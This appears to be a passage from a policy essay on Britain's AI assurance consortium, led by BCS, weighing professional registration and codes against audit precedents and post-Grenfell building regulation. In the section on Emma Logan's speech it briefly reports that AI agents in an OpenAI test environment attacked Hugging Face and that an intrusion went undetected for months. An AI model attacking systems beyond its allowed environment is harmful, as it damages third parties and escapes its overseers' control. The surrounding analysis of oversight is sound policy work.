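The department launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 8 June 2026 and put BCS in charge of it for an initial year. Emma McGuigan, a BCS Fellow, is its chair and Gunn its vice-chair. The other founding members are the national bodies for accreditation, standards and measurement, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts, including Adam Leon Smith, who chaired the BCS group that wrote against a pause in AI development in 2023. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group to represent the companies "building, buying and deploying AI", according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

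BCS lists five areas of work, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Area | Planned for the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of the skills and competencies that assurers need |
| Ethics | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Information | Requirements for access to information about AI systems |
| Data standards | Recommendations on standards and on working with other countries' systems |
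| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and a paper on the profession's future |

According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements was "underway" by September 2026, but the field still had no agreed framework of competencies and "no professional body to set and uphold standards". On 30 November, Buckley (2026), in another techUK publication, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, still described the consortium only as "driving work on the profession". Almost six months in, then, the consortium had a plan and some drafting to show, which is not slow for a committee of this kind, since the British competence criteria for safety-related software took ten years.

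BCS compares AI assurers to financial auditors, who independently check a company's accounts. British law requires larger companies to have an audit, requires auditors to register, and gives them a right to see the company's books. AI assurers have no such legal backing, so a company can decline an assessment or limit what the assessor sees. Even with an auditor's powers, KPMG approved the accounts of the construction company Carillion less than a year before Carillion collapsed in 2018.

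The consortium could still give its code some force. It could forbid assurers from certifying a system when the developer has refused them information they need. It could also require them to state on every certificate what they did not examine, and to report a serious danger to a regulator if the client ignores it. These would be real safety duties, because some assurers would lose contracts by obeying them. A code that only asked for integrity and independence would be easier to agree on by June 2027.

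### Emma Logan's argument from the 2026 incidents

Emma Logan made the public case for this work in a speech in Edinburgh in September 2026. She began with the attack on Hugging Face and argued that AI assurance had reached the point at which other occupations had acquired training, codes and oversight. Doctors train for years under professional rules, she said, because bad medical judgement can ruin lives.

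O'Sullivan said that organisations were becoming "desperate for assurance". Boards want to know whether the AI they buy is safe, investors want to understand the risks, and the public want to know whether anyone has properly examined systems that may affect their jobs, money or health. She said the consortium would help build "some of the foundations" of the new profession.

Logan was right that the incidents showed a need for outside scrutiny. But most of the people on her list buy or use finished products, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test environment inside OpenAI. An assurer hired by a British bank to examine a chatbot would not have seen that environment. In the Australian case, OpenAI did not notice a June intrusion until August, so faster detection and a duty to tell the victim would have helped more than a register of assurers.

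Some of techUK's proposals fit these incidents better. Buckley's paper recommends continuous monitoring instead of one-off assessments, and recommends that the government include AI in existing incident-reporting rules. The paper covers energy, water, transport and other essential services, where most organisations buy their AI. The two proposals would not necessarily cover a laboratory testing its own agents, but a regulator could extend them to laboratories without waiting for a new profession.

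### What became compulsory after Grenfell

Britain tightened its rules on building work after the fire at Grenfell Tower in London on 14 June 2017, which killed 72 people. Combustible cladding, added during a refurbishment, spread the fire up the outside of the building.

Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. In England, the strictest rules cover higher-risk buildings, which are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall and contain at least two homes. Hospitals and care homes of that height also count while they are being designed and built. Since October 2023, builders have needed the Building Safety Regulator's approval before starting work on a new higher-risk building, and nobody may move in until the regulator has issued a completion certificate. The main designer and main contractor must be competent, and the client must check that they are.

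Building inspectors have had to register since 2024, and an unregistered person may not do their work. The law does not require most engineers to register. The Engineering Council offers a special registration for higher-risk buildings and has written a version of its competence standard for them, and a client may ask for this registration because it is a convenient way to show competence. In 2024 the public inquiry recommended that the law go further for fire engineers, with a protected profession and an independent body to regulate it, and the government accepted this in February 2025.

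Architects were already on a statutory register before the Grenfell Tower fire, and that did not prevent it. The inquiry found that Studio E, the architects who worked on the refurbishment, bore a very significant degree of responsibility. The Architects Registration Board (ARB) has since rewritten its code, and its *Consultation on the Architects Code of Conduct and Practice Analysis Report* cites Grenfell among the reasons.

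Parliament therefore relied mainly on controlling building work, and required the people who inspect it to register. A manager who overrules a worried engineer still has to get the regulator to approve the design. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a rule requiring companies to get a public authority's approval before releasing, or even training, a very capable model, with registered inspectors examining the model. BCS was not asking for anything like this in its 2023 campaign, which favoured regulating uses of AI rather than the technology.

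Requiring approval can also cause delays. In 2025 the Building Safety Regulator often took many months over decisions it was meant to make in 12 weeks, and developers complained that it was holding up new homes. An AI regulator would face the same shortage of qualified inspectors, and would have to assess models that change much faster than tower blocks. Registering assurers now could ease that shortage, whatever powers a future government gave them, which may be the best argument for the consortium.

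### Whom registration would reach

BCS responds to the objection that its register is voluntary by saying that employers should require it. It cites the Government Economic Service, which assesses people before they take economists' posts in the civil service. That is a useful precedent for testing competence, but there the employer sets the standard, whereas BCS wants an outside body to set it for technologists and is proposing its own register for the purpose.

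The 2025 report is also mainly about the public sector. BCS would extend registration through the supply chain, starting with the senior people who deliver government contracts. If a department bought a system for sorting benefit claims from a British supplier that had built it on an American company's large model, the supplier's lead engineers would need to register. The people who trained the model probably would not, although a hidden flaw in it could affect every claim.

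In its response to the government's AI plan of January 2025, BCS called for all AI practitioners to register, ideally with chartered status. If Parliament made registration a legal requirement, it would cover staff at companies that train large models in Britain, such as Google DeepMind in London, but not their colleagues abroad, and a company could move the work there.

Registered staff would still need protection when they spoke up. In a poll of 280 British software engineers that Engprax commissioned in October 2023, 75 percent said they had faced retaliation the last time they reported wrongdoing at work. The sample was small, and the figure is far higher than the share of BCS members who have described threats. But registered staff could lose a title as well as a job, which gives them more reason to be cautious about speaking up unless their institute promises to support them.

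BCS comes closest to addressing the companies with the largest models through the consortium's work on access to information and cooperation with other countries. Even the government has limited power over them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but depends on the companies' goodwill because it cannot legally compel them to share a model. They also think this access has been under threat. A chartered assurer with a voluntary code would have even less leverage.
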